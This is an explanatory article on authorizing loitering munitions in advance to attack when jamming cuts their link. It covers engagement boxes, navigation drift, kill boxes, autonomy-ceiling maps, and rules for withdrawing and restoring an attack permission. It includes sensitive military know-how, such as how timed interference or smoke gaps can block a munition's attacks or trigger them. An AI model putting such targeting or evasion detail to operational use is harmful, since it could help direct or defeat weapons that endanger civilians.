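# Authorizing Attacks in Advance: Pre-Delegated Engagement Authority for Weapons Without a Communications Link

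## What does it mean to authorize an attack before the target is found?

Pre-delegated engagement authority, or advance authorization, is a commander's permission to attack within stated limits, given before anyone knows the specific target. The limits typically include a bounded area (the engagement box), a kind of object that the weapon's sensors can recognize (the target class) and a period after which the permission lapses (the time window). Commanders have long given such permission to soldiers and ships' crews. Giving it to a weapon is harder because software must apply the limits with nobody at hand to interpret them. The usual example today is the loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. These drones normally depend on a radio link to an operator, and jamming often cuts that link in the war in Ukraine.

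Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition toward a square of ground thirty kilometres away, where intelligence officers suspect the enemy hides an air-defence radar. Nobody has seen the radar that day. The flight takes eighteen minutes at 100 kilometres an hour, but the link fails after ten. The crew can no longer see the camera picture, approve a strike or call one off. The munition then follows instructions that someone loaded before launch. It may fly home, circle in case the link returns, or crash on empty ground. It may also continue to the square and attack a radar if its sensors find one there. Only this last option needs advance authorization.

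### Where a person acts in an engagement

An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target. It has five steps. First, a sensor finds an object. Second, a person or a program identifies it by matching the sensor data to a description of something the weapon may attack. The third step is the decision to attack that object at that time and place, given what is next to it. The fourth is the strike. Fifth, there may be a chance to abort before impact, for instance because a bus has pulled up.

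Militaries divide these steps between people and machines in four main ways.

| Step | Approving each strike | Supervising with a veto | Launching at a chosen target | Authorizing in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors or operator | Sensors | A person, before launch | Sensors, inside the engagement box |
| Identify | Operator confirms | Software | A person, before launch | Software, against the target class |
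| Decide | Operator, each time | Software, unless the operator objects | A person, before launch | Commander for the class, before launch; software for the individual object |
| Strike | Weapon, on command | Weapon | Weapon, homing on the chosen object | Weapon |
| Abort | Operator, while the link lasts | Operator, while the link lasts | Usually nobody | Only rules stored on board |

Where the table shows software deciding, no person makes a judgment at that moment. The system attacks when what it detects matches a stored description. Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, calls this description a target profile. Its paper *Target profiles* (2020) defines the term as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force.

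Losing the link affects each arrangement differently. If the crew has to approve each strike, the munition cannot attack, because no approval can reach it. If the crew launched it at a radar they had already located, it can still complete the attack, provided the radar has not moved. Under supervision with a veto, the munition receives no signal whether the operator agrees with the strike or his objection cannot get through. If the designers let silence count as consent, a lost link turns supervision into advance authorization, possibly without anyone having set limits suited to it.

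People in the field call the approval arrangement "human in the loop" and the veto arrangement "human on the loop". The terms are loose and, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out, they are not agreed legal categories. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on these weapons in 2023, would drop them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he argues that "loop" suggests continuous oversight that even ordinary guided weapons lack. In his example, which is close to the case above, a pilot fires a future air-to-air missile where no communications work. The missile switches on its seeker, searches with an image-recognition program and destroys what it finds, and nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz argues that human judgment is still present, exercised by the commander who authorized force and the operator who fired. He is right about where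 the people are involved, but whether their judgment is enough is the main dispute over advance authorization.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that covers such weapons in the US forces, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". The definition includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who can override them. A person activates a weapon by launching it, as would normally happen with the loitering munition, or by switching it on, as with a ship's gun.

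The directive's wording may change, because in June 2026 the White House ordered the department to update it within 90 days (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) quotes a slightly longer wording from the chair of the expert group in the United Nations talks on these weapons, who describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention by its operator. In November 2026, governments agreed to continue the talks and spend two years on an instrument, without a mandate to make it binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

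All these definitions depend on the word "select". In the US glossary, it means picking out an individual target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, rather than a general class or a type, such as a model of tank. A commander who orders an attack on "any air-defence radar in this square before noon" has therefore described a class and left the weapon to select the target. A weapon given advance authorization therefore counts as autonomous, however narrow the limits.

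The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the law of war, reaches the same conclusion from the user's side. According to its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, these weapons differ from others in that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. Neil Davison, an ICRC adviser, says in the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike.

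### Mines, homing missiles and fixed coordinates

That last description also fits a landmine. Whatever presses or passes a mine sets it off, and the person who laid it doesn't know who the victim will be or when it will explode. The US directive excludes mines, but they resemble the weapons it covers. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, lists declared minefields next to kill boxes (map squares that commanders open and close to fire by the clock) in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a post for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. He treats both as ways of making a commander's judgment about a place binding on the weapons used there. However, a simple mine stays armed until something sets it off or someone clears it, and a pressure fuse defines its targets very crudely. A loitering munition under advance authorization searches for its target, carries a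 much finer description of it, and should stop when its time window closes. A mine with a self-destruct timer falls somewhere between the two.

A fire-and-forget missile also flies without further human input, but the Department of Defense counts it as semi-autonomous. This is because crews are supposed to fire it so that, when its seeker switches on, the only objects in view are probably the ones the operator picked. The classification therefore depends on tactics as much as hardware. A missile fired at a ship the crew saw a minute ago is semi-autonomous, but the same missile selects its own target if the crew fires it toward a strait where enemy ships might be.

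A strike on fixed coordinates is the easiest to distinguish from an autonomous attack. The planner knows the object, such as a bridge, and the missile flies to a set point and explodes there whether or not anything has changed. The planner may be wrong about the bridge, but the missile does not select a target. In an autonomous attack, planners "do not stipulate specific times and places" for the use of force, in the words of Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), and leave sensors and software to carry out the human decision.

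A reported strike in Ukraine shows how small the difference can be between attacking a chosen target and authorizing a weapon to find one. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, operators steered the drone to the station, and its software then selected the specific object to hit, apparently propane tanks. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to image recognition, in the wreckage. If the operators had already chosen the station as their target, this looks like a guided weapon picking its aim point. If they sent the drone to find something worth hitting there, it was autonomous, with an engagement box the size of a forecourt. Investigators are much less likely to learn from wreckage what the operators ordered than what computer the drone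 carried.

### Why links fail

A radio signal weakens with the square of distance in open air: twice as far, a quarter as strong. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequency that the munition's receiver uses, and the link holds or fails according to how the two signals compare at that receiver. With similar antennas, the comparison is

jamming ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

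If a jammer with the same power as the operator's transmitter sits on the munition's route, twenty kilometres from the launch point, the two signals arrive equally strong six minutes into the flight, when the munition is ten kilometres from each. At ten minutes the munition is 16.7 kilometres from the operator and 3.3 from the jammer, and the jamming is 25 times as strong as the operator's signal. A jammer with ten times the power would reach that ratio a little after minute seven. The defender has the advantage because every kilometre forward weakens the operator's signal and strengthens the jammer's. Good radio design raises the ratio a link can tolerate but does not change this pattern.

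Jamming works on receivers, so noise near the munition blocks the commands sent to it, but the video it sends back may still get through. An operator can therefore watch a strike without being able to stop it.

Links also fail without any enemy action. Drone radios mostly need a clear line between the two antennas, and the Earth's curvature limits how far that line can reach. A common rule of thumb puts the radio horizon, in kilometres, at 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two antenna heights in metres. For a crew with a ten-metre mast and a munition at 100 metres, that is about 54 kilometres, more than the thirty in the example. But when the munition dives on its target, it drops below the crew's horizon at about 17 metres, and the link is lost in the last moments of the attack. Terrain can cut the link earlier. On the same thirty-kilometre path, a fifty-metre ridge at the halfway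 point is enough to block the signal while the munition is still at 100 metres.

A planner with a good map can predict where the horizon or hills will block the communications link. But jammers move, and their crews switch them on without notice, so jamming may cut the link at any point in the flight. An authorization meant to cover jamming has to be complete at launch.

### How deep the drone zone runs in Ukraine

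Soldiers in Ukraine call the strip along the front where drones watch and strike almost everything that moves the "kill zone". It has grown quickly. In Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?*, a Ukrainian drone officer recalled that it was 3 to 5 kilometres deep in 2023–24. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026), Ukraine expanded a programme called Drone Line around the start of 2025 to push the zone from 10 to 15 kilometres beyond the enemy's forward troops.

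Estimates for 2026 are higher, though they do not all measure the same thing. In April the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said units in the Drone Line programme create zones up to 15 kilometres deep, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Drone Line units strike every fourth enemy target* (2026). In May Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, put the depth at 25 kilometres or more on each side, depending on the sector, counting regular sorties and successful strikes but not the longest flights, as Levytska (2026) reports in *Kill zone on both sides of front line reaches 25 km*. A corps commander near Pokrovsk gave 20 to 25 kilometres and expected 30 by the end of the year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* (2026). NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026), published on 5 October, gives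 the newest figure, roughly 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) on either side. Single strikes go much farther, 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (2026).

The depth of the belt shows how far into jammed territory a crew now has to reach from a position that is itself under attack. None of these figures measures how often links fail. Piloted drones regularly strike at 25 kilometres within the belt, which suggests that many links hold, by radio or by fiber-optic cable. Carey writes that jamming inside the belt "routinely severs the operator's link", but he gives no rate.

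### Speed and scarce operators

Carey argues against approving every strike because approval needs a communications link, time to decide, and an operator with attention to spare. Arguments for autonomy often treat these needs as one, but each calls for a different remedy.

Speed is the oldest reason for authorizing attacks in advance. The US Navy has used Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down incoming missiles, since 1980. According to Horowitz, an operator normally controls it directly and switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track. The operator is aboard the ship, still connected to the gun, and can switch it back. The Pentagon has since extended the argument from defending ships to targeting in general. Its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous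 systems", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The same document also describes a future in which AI starts actions "with human monitoring", which needs a working link.

Ukraine is also short of people. It has far fewer troops than Russia, and Rob Lee, an analyst who follows the war from Ukraine, told NPR that in many places it holds the line with fewer than ten soldiers per mile. His figure is for infantry, but drone crews are under pressure too, and Carey describes a Ukrainian plan for fewer operators to supervise more aircraft. An army can ease this shortage by training more operators or launching fewer drones at once.

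A lost link leads to advance authorization more directly than speed or scarce staff do, because more or faster operators cannot help if they cannot communicate with the munition. When the problem is speed or staffing, an operator with a veto can still technically supervise the attack. Carey doubts the worth of this supervision, writing that an operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". A weapon acquired for one of these reasons can also serve another. Once an army has a munition that can finish its attack under jamming, a single operator can launch twenty of them even when every link works.

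## What limits does a commander set, and what happens when conditions change?

Since an authorization meant to cover jamming has to be complete at launch, it must turn everything the commander would want to check before a strike into a test that the software can run alone. In its simplest form an authorization is one rule:

attack allowed = weapon inside the box AND clock inside the window AND object matches the class with enough confidence AND object not on the protected list AND strikes so far below the cap

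All five conditions have to hold at once. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a paper on permissions for AI software agents, contrasts such a rule with a weighted score, in which a high mark on one check makes up for a low mark on another. A weighted score could let a munition with a near-certain radar match attack two kilometres outside the box, which the rule would forbid. In the paper's version of the rule, a check that returns no answer counts as a refusal, so a munition that cannot determine its position is not allowed to attack, even if it is over the right field.

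Sari writes that target selection in military doctrine is a process of several stages that narrows a pool of candidates. When authority is delegated in advance, the commander does the early narrowing and the software does the rest. Each condition therefore combines something the commander vouches for with a check the munition performs later, and either can be wrong.

### Where the weapon may strike, and until when

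A commander who draws the box vouches that an attack on this kind of target is acceptable anywhere inside it. That is easy when the box fits tightly around a military site. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, cites an American example from the 2018 United Nations talks, in which a weapon is confined to an enemy headquarters complex and the whole area is a military objective, as it might be for artillery. A square of farmland where intelligence officers suspect a radar is a harder case, because most of what is in it is not a military objective.

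The munition must track its own position to enforce the box. Satellite positioning is accurate to within metres, but an enemy who jams the link may well jam satellite signals too. The munition then falls back on inertial navigation, which starts from the last good position and adds up every turn and acceleration since. Small measurement errors also add up, so the estimate drifts from the true position.

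Suppose the box is a square with sides of 10 kilometres, and the estimate drifts by at most 1 kilometre an hour. After two hours the munition may be up to 2 kilometres from where its software places it, in any direction. To be sure of staying inside, it must keep 2 kilometres away from every edge by its own reckoning. That leaves a square with sides of 6 kilometres, or 36 of the original 100 square kilometres. In general,

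safe area = (side of the box − 2 × drift per hour × hours since the last good position)²

The safe area is 64 square kilometres after one hour, 16 after three and zero after five. Drift therefore imposes a time limit regardless of the one in the authorization. These figures assume that drift never exceeds 1 kilometre an hour. If that rate is only the median, half of all munitions will drift farther than the margin allows.

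In the earlier example of an eighteen-minute flight, a munition that lost both its link and satellite navigation at minute ten would arrive with an error of about 130 metres. An hour of circling would add a kilometre. A camera that matches the ground to a stored map can reset the error if the ground has recognizable features.

The condition as written has a gap, because a munition just inside the box can detect and hit a radar just outside it. A careful designer would also test the target's position, but the munition calculates that from its own position and the angle of its sensor, which adds further error.

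By setting a time window, the commander vouches that what the staff knew at launch will stay true until the window closes, for instance that no column of refugees will arrive and no friendly infantry will advance into the square. An onboard clock enforces the window without a link. Even a cheap quartz clock drifts by only a few seconds a day, although an enemy could feed a false time to a munition that resets its clock from satellite signals.

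The more likely failure is that the clock is right but the information is out of date. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026), also about software agents, gives a short proof that a system that stores a permission and never recomputes it will eventually act on one that no longer holds, because the conditions behind it keep changing. A munition can recompute whatever depends on its own sensors, but it cannot find out that a brigade has moved. The time window is the only protection against changes of that sort, and its length should be set by the fact that can change fastest. If friendly infantry could reach the square an hour after the last report, the munition has at most 42 minutes to search after its 18-minute flight, and less if the report was old at launch.

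### What it may strike, and how often

The class condition requires the commander to vouch that anything matching the description, in this place and at this time, is a lawful target. Software on the weapon gives each match a confidence score and checks it against a threshold, but it can still accept a false target or reject a real one. Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium scenario in which the attackers' sensors stopped recognizing tanks as military objectives after the enemy laid tires on them. A software update fixed the problem but raised the question of when a change made in hours needs a new legal review.

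False matches matter more for civilians, and their number depends on how many other vehicles are in the box. Software might recognize 95 percent of real radars and mistake one in a thousand other vehicles for a radar. In a box with one radar and twenty other vehicles, about 2 percent of its matches would be wrong. With 500 other vehicles, about a third would be. A higher threshold for declaring a match would reduce false matches but cause the software to miss more radars. A commander who authorizes an attack in the box is therefore relying on an estimate of its traffic as much as on the software's accuracy.

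*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) proposes limits on target type, time, area and effects, along with controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out for the duration of an operation. A force that can clear the area depends much less on the accuracy of the weapon's classifier.

A protected list contains the hospitals, schools, shelters and friendly positions that the munition must spare. The commander vouches that the list is complete. The munition stores the coordinates with a margin around each, and may also carry software that recognizes protective emblems. Drift widens the margins as it shrinks the box. After two hours of the drift above, a hospital's 500-metre margin must grow to 2.5 kilometres, covering nearly 20 square kilometres. If the hospital is at the centre of the box, only about 16 of the box's remaining 36 square kilometres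 lie outside the margin.

A munition that can't determine its position may not attack, but an object missing from the protected list passes the check whether the staff cleared it or didn't know about it. An unlisted barn where families are sheltering would therefore pass. Deveraux nevertheless wants policy to rely mainly on prohibitions. He mentions banning attacks on people and on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, and he considers it too restrictive to permit only easily distinguished targets such as air-defence systems. He argues that prohibitions leave commanders room to judge each mission, though without a communications link they can do so only before launch.

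The cap on strikes reflects how much destruction the commander thinks the operation justifies. A single loitering munition cannot exceed a cap of one because it destroys itself when it strikes, and a drone that drops several bombs can count them. But if an operator launches twenty munitions into one box with a cap of three, and they cannot communicate with one another, none can count the others' strikes and all twenty may attack. The operator can avoid this by launching only three, or by giving three of them separate parts of the box and holding back the rest. A counter also registers attempts rather than results, so attacks on three decoys would use up the cap.

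Some of the five conditions depend on the same position measurement, so they can fail together. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals (spoofing) can make a munition compute a position inside the box when it is over a town. The same false position moves the hospital's margin to the wrong place. The drift calculation doesn't protect against this, because it starts only when the software detects that the genuine signals have been lost.

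### How armed forces already set such limits

Commanders have imposed limits like these on human crews for decades. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces kill boxes to the late 1970s, when planners in South Korea and West Germany drew grids to coordinate bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery. Once a kill box is open, crews can attack inside it without clearing each strike with other forces nearby, but they must still identify each target as hostile. For a munition without a link, the order that opens the kill box has to cover both coordination and identification.

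Commanders may also mark no-fire areas around a kill box. Nobody may fire into these areas without approval from the headquarters that drew them, except in narrow cases such as self-defence. The no-fire areas correspond to the protected list.

The history of kill boxes suggests that such orders are hard to turn into software. A 2005 manual for all the US services assumed that planning systems would adopt the new procedures, but they did not. The main air-planning system kept a 2004 message format that had no code for the kill box as the manual defined it, and doctrine writers discovered this only in 2020. A test in 2021 produced a format that the fielded systems could process, but staff still had to track by hand whether each box was open or closed. In *Kill Box Update*, Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith (2008) had already warned that repeated changes to the procedures may have confused the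 services. The current manual, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution, so outsiders cannot check how far it solved the problem.

Fillman and DeFore recommend that every kill box appear on the airspace control order or an update to it, since crews cannot coordinate around a box they don't know about. At the start of past large campaigns, staffs may have issued as many as twelve updates a day, or one every two hours. A pilot can receive these updates by radio, but a munition without a link keeps the version in force at launch. At that rate, an update would normally be issued during a two-hour window, and the munition would not receive it.

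Since 2009 the manual has based kill boxes on a worldwide grid whose smallest cells measure five minutes of latitude by five of longitude, roughly 9 by 6 kilometres in eastern Ukraine. After two hours of the drift in the example above, a munition could safely use only about a fifth of such a cell.

Air defenders use a different set of limits, called weapons control statuses. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" lets them attack what they have positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" lets them attack anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Crews may therefore attack an unidentified object under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

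The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay, proposes the same statuses for autonomous weapons, with the most permissive available only where targets are easy to tell apart. It argues that tight or free would be defensible in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, but that a weapon in central Tehran should be on hold. The proposal is appealing because officers already know the terms and a commander answers for each status. But weapons free is a poor fit for the strait. If, as the essay assumes, civilian traffic is minimal and warships have a recognizable signature, weapons tight is enough. If some merchant ships remain, weapons free would let a munition attack any of them that it failed to identify as friendly. Under hold, a munition that is out of contact cannot attack at all.

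On Aegis warships, software applies limits that the commander has chosen. The ship's radar detects a threat, computers merge its sensor data into one track, and the sequence from detection to engagement takes seconds, according to NAVSEA, which builds the US Navy's ships. Carey's Lieber Institute post explains that the commander selects among "doctrines" instead of approving each intercept. Doctrines here are stored instructions for how much the system does by itself against which threats. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military standard for combat-system manuals, describes crews inserting doctrine by hand to adjust the system's automated reactions. The right choice depends partly on the weather. CIMSEC, a maritime security website, quotes a passage that lists "missile doctrine selection" among the matters the environment affects, since clutter from rain, sea and land disturbs radar tracking.

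The US Navy has extended this approach to other ships. In June 1993, engineers aboard the landing ship *Whidbey Island* combined data from several sensors into one picture and connected it to a missile launcher and a Phalanx gun. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) call the result a "doctrine-controlled combat system". It is a good precedent for writing limits in advance but a weaker one for operating without a communications link, because the crew is on board and can step in, as with the Phalanx alone. Carey accepts this, writing that a warship is slow and mostly defensive, with many people for each machine.

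Deveraux finds no comparable guidance for land forces on using autonomous weapons, and proposes some. Staffs would fill in a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. They would refine the permitted targets for each phase of an operation, as fire-support officers already do for each type of munition. They would also state in their orders what justifies using the weapon, such as jamming or a lack of air support. The level of command that authorizes a launch would depend on the risk. A division or joint task force would decide whether to launch weapons that fly deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release less controversial ones.

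### Carey's map of autonomy ceilings

Deveraux's checklist produces one set of limits for a mission. Carey objects to relying on a single set because a drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon's position and an empty stretch of enemy land in one flight. If the limits suit the village, the drone is of little use over the empty land. He therefore proposes setting limits for each area on the map.

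Under his scheme, certifiers rate how reliably each system performs each "program", a combination of target classes, rules and level of autonomy. Commanders divide the area of operations into cells, classify each by risk and set an autonomy ceiling with an expiry time. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a system with the right rating may attack a defined class of target on its own until the ceiling expires. In a cell with a hospital, only a system with a higher rating may do so, and the others need direct human control. The drone carries the map and changes program when it crosses a boundary or at a set time. When a ceiling expires, the drone drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation.

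A lower-rated munition over the hospital cell is therefore not permitted to attack when the link is down. The scheme's main advantage is that this restriction applies without anyone sending a message. It also leaves a record of each cell's author, rating, time of issue and expiry, so investigators of a bad strike can ask whether the commander classified the cell correctly and whether the system deserved its rating.

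Carey sees his scheme as compatible with an idea from David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Omand would turn the law-of-war checklist into weights that a commander assigns and the machine optimizes across. Weights suit a judgment such as proportionality, which balances expected civilian harm against military advantage. If they were applied to the box or the window, however, a valuable enough target could outweigh an expired authorization. The two approaches are compatible only if the hard limits come first and the weights apply to what remains.

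Carey concedes that the hard problems remain, mainly getting the designations right and keeping them right as the battle moves. Civilian risk will always trade off against military effectiveness, and a certified rating does not guarantee safety. He regards these problems as familiar because staffs already produce the intelligence the map would need.

Smaller cells take much more staff work to designate. A stretch of front 20 kilometres wide and 25 deep contains 500 cells of one square kilometre. If every designation lasts two hours, staff must issue 6,000 a day, which takes 100 hours of work at one minute each. Cells with sides of 5 kilometres reduce this to 240 designations and four hours a day, but then a single hospital lowers the ceiling over 25 square kilometres. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome machine-drafted overlays, as long as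 people decide at a scale they can actually review. That condition is sensible, because a commander who approves thousands of drafted cells without properly reviewing them would be in the same position as the operator whom Carey criticizes for approving machine-generated targets in seconds.

Drift also limits how fine the map can be. A munition can be sure which cell it is in only if the cell is wider than twice its position error. After two hours of drift at 1 kilometre an hour, the cell must be more than 4 kilometres wide. Carey proposes that a system whose uncertainty exceeds a cell's tolerance should not be certified to act autonomously there. This is safe, but it means that the detailed maps he wants for fast-moving drones work only for drones that have recently had a good position fix.

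Carey also rejects relying on program selection alone because a commander cannot change the program once the link is gone. The commander cannot change a map loaded before launch then either. If a field hospital moves into an empty cell ten minutes after launch, the cell stays open to attack until it expires.

### When the evidence gets worse in flight

Jamming, smoke and decoys can keep a munition from running its checks reliably, which raises the question of what it may still do. Oktenli (2026), an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions that a weapon's software may take without new human input. He proposes that this set should shrink as soon as the evidence supporting it gets worse, and expand again only when better evidence lasts.

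If the munition instead used one threshold, losing permission below it and regaining it above, permission would switch on and off repeatedly whenever the evidence hovered around that threshold. Oktenli calls this flapping. Thermostats can have the same problem. A heater that switched at exactly 20 degrees would turn on and off all day, so designers let it come on at 19 and go off at 21. Engineers call this gap hysteresis.

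The timeline below uses invented numbers and follows a munition that needs a confidence of 0.90 to attack. Under the second rule, recovery also requires thirty seconds without a bad reading.

| Time | What the sensors produce | One threshold both ways | Shrink at once, recover after 30 clean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Clear view, 0.95 | May attack | May attack |
| 10 s | Smoke, 0.84 | May not | May not |
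| 16 s | Gap in the smoke, 0.92 | May attack | May not |
| 19 s | Smoke, 0.85 | May not | May not |
| 27 s | Gap, 0.93 | May attack | May not |
| 30 s | Smoke, 0.83 | May not | May not |
| 40 s | Smoke gone, 0.95 | May attack | May not |
| 70 s | Still clear, 0.95 | May attack | May attack |

With a single threshold, the permission changes six times in forty seconds. Whoever controls the smoke could time a gap for the moment a decoy or a bus is in view. Oktenli's rule withholds permission during both short gaps, but also for half a minute after the smoke has gone. In that time the munition flies about 800 metres, and a real radar may switch off or drive away.

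Oktenli would let a weapon regain a permission through a waiting period, independent corroboration, new input from an operator or a combination of these. He thinks the waiting time should vary, because a defensive gun facing a mass attack needs to recover faster than a loitering munition near civilians. He asks designers to list what must be true for each action, including navigating, tracking and attacking, and to show the list to lawyers before the weapon enters service. They should write separate rules for losing and regaining permission. Each regained permission should stay tied to the evidence that justified it, so that a new target track or software version cancels it. Testers should then try to defeat the recovery rule, for example with pulsed jamming, and plot what the weapon may do from moment to moment.

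The requirement to tie permission to evidence matters when the link returns for a few seconds, because an operator may approve a strike based on a picture that is out of date by the time the approval arrives. *Trust Is Not a Score* addresses the same problem in software agents by rerunning every check after a person approves the action.

Oktenli argues that Pentagon test procedures call for electronic attack, adversarial inputs and degraded states, but do not make it standard to measure a weapon's permission state over time. He also cites a recent essay on bringing autonomous weapons into the targeting process, published in the US Army journal *Military Review*. According to him, it recommends that commanders encode their target standards and attack guidance in the weapon, supervise its performance continuously and withdraw its delegated authority when the weapon becomes unreliable. He adds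 that restoring authority also needs a rule. If the munition is out of contact, even the withdrawal has to be automatic, because the commander can neither see its performance failing nor send the order.

Oktenli gives no test results for his rule. The closest evidence, from a simulation of software agents, is mixed. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a policy that restricts an agent quickly when its trustworthiness falls. When the fall was abrupt, the policy cut permissions in the same time interval. When the same fall was gradual, the restriction did not trigger, and the agent kept too much authority for most of the decline, longer than under a symmetric rule. The researchers suggest a fallback that responds to the level of trust, which implies that no single step of the gradual decline was large enough to trigger the restriction. Inertial drift is also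 gradual, and no single minute of it looks like a failure. A munition therefore has to compare its total position error with a fixed limit, as the calculation for the box does, rather than wait for a sudden drop.

### Could an enemy jam its way to safety?

If a weapon's permissions shrink when its evidence is bad, an enemy who knows this can jam constantly to create a sanctuary. Oktenli raises this objection but says it does not justify leaving permissions unchanged. He argues that a weapon with full authority and bad evidence has not defeated the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission".

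His remedy is to decide before the mission what the weapon may still do in a degraded state, and to remove only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. A munition that may no longer attack can still navigate, hold a track, relay data or return. It might still be allowed to attack some target classes if several independent onboard sensors agree, while others would need outside confirmation. This is more permissive than Deveraux's reading of the US directive, under which a weapon must self-destruct or return if it can neither complete its mission within its limits nor get new guidance. Deveraux calls this requirement an extra burden for units that fight under jamming.

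For a munition with an advance authorization, the reply works fairly well against continuous jamming. Losing the link should not affect the munition, because the commander wrote the limits for that case. Losing satellite positioning shrinks the box at the rate calculated earlier, which hardly matters for a munition that arrives within twenty minutes but matters a great deal for one that circles for three hours. Continuous jamming also reveals the jammer's position. A munition that homes on enemy radar signals, such as the Israeli Harpy, does not need an image of its target, so smoke does not interfere with it.

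Short bursts of interference are a more serious problem. Oktenli points out that they can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, and argues from this against restoring permission to attack too quickly. They are also a reason not to restore it too slowly. If recovery takes thirty seconds of clean readings, an enemy who spoils one reading every twenty-nine seconds keeps the munition from ever attacking.

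*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes the same tactic against software agents and calls it an authority-denial attack. It recommends acting at once on confirmed, critical failures, asking for corroboration when the signs are ambiguous, and considering a design that limits the loss of authority to the tasks the evidence affects. A munition could apply this by using a second sensor to confirm the target when smoke blocks the first. With only one sensor, the designer has to choose a recovery time, and an enemy can exploit a short one to trigger attacks or a long one to prevent them. Over a village, it is safer to err toward a long recovery time, and the commander has to accept that some radars will escape.

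## How does a radar-hunting loitering munition work within such limits?

An air-defence radar finds aircraft by transmitting, and some missiles can home on its transmissions. During the Vietnam War, North Vietnamese crews learned to defeat such missiles by switching their radars off and on, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*. A crew can outlast a missile that flies for a few minutes by keeping its radar off for ten. In the 1980s, both the United States and Israel developed a weapon that could circle overhead and wait for the radar to transmit again.

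The American version was Tacit Rainbow, a small jet-powered missile. Bombers and fighters were to release swarms of them ahead of the main attack. Each missile would fly to an area set before launch and search it for radars. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991) describes the targets as "preprogrammed threat emitters" (an emitter is anything that transmits). The seeker had to identify these targets in place of a pilot. The programme was expected to cost about 4 billion dollars. It had overrun badly by 1987, mainly because of trouble with the seeker's software, according to *Northrop AGM/BGM-136 Tacit Rainbow*, a page in a directory of US missiles. The Pentagon cancelled the missile in 1991 to save money.

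Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) still sells the Israeli version, the Harpy, which it describes in *HARPY* (2025) as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". Several air forces operate it, according to IAI's product page.

### One flight, from the map to the dive

IAI does not publish the rules the Harpy's seeker uses to accept or reject a signal, so the numbers below are invented. The sequence follows from IAI's description and from how radar works.

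Suppose an air force wants to send aircraft through a valley at dawn. Planners draw an engagement box over the part where they expect air-defence batteries, and a commander approves it. IAI advertises that crews can launch the Harpy without knowing where the radars are, but the box matters more when planners know less about those locations.

Analysts who may never hear of the mission record enemy radars, sometimes years in advance, and store what distinguishes each type: its frequency, its pulse length, the interval between pulses and the way its beam sweeps. Planners then define the target class by choosing which entries to load. One entry might cover any signal between 3.0 and 3.1 gigahertz whose pulses arrive a thousandth of a second apart, give or take 5 percent. Planners also set the route and the time at which the search ends.

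A crew launches the munition from a canister on a truck or ship and takes no further part in the attack. Jamming communications with a Harpy would not stop it from attacking, because it does not need a link to do so.

Over the valley, the seeker picks up pulses and the software compares them with the loaded entries. The munition can usually detect the radar long before the radar detects it, because a radar's pulse weakens with the square of the distance on the way out and the echo weakens by the same factor on the way back. Doubling the distance cuts the signal reaching the munition to a quarter and the echo reaching the radar to a sixteenth.

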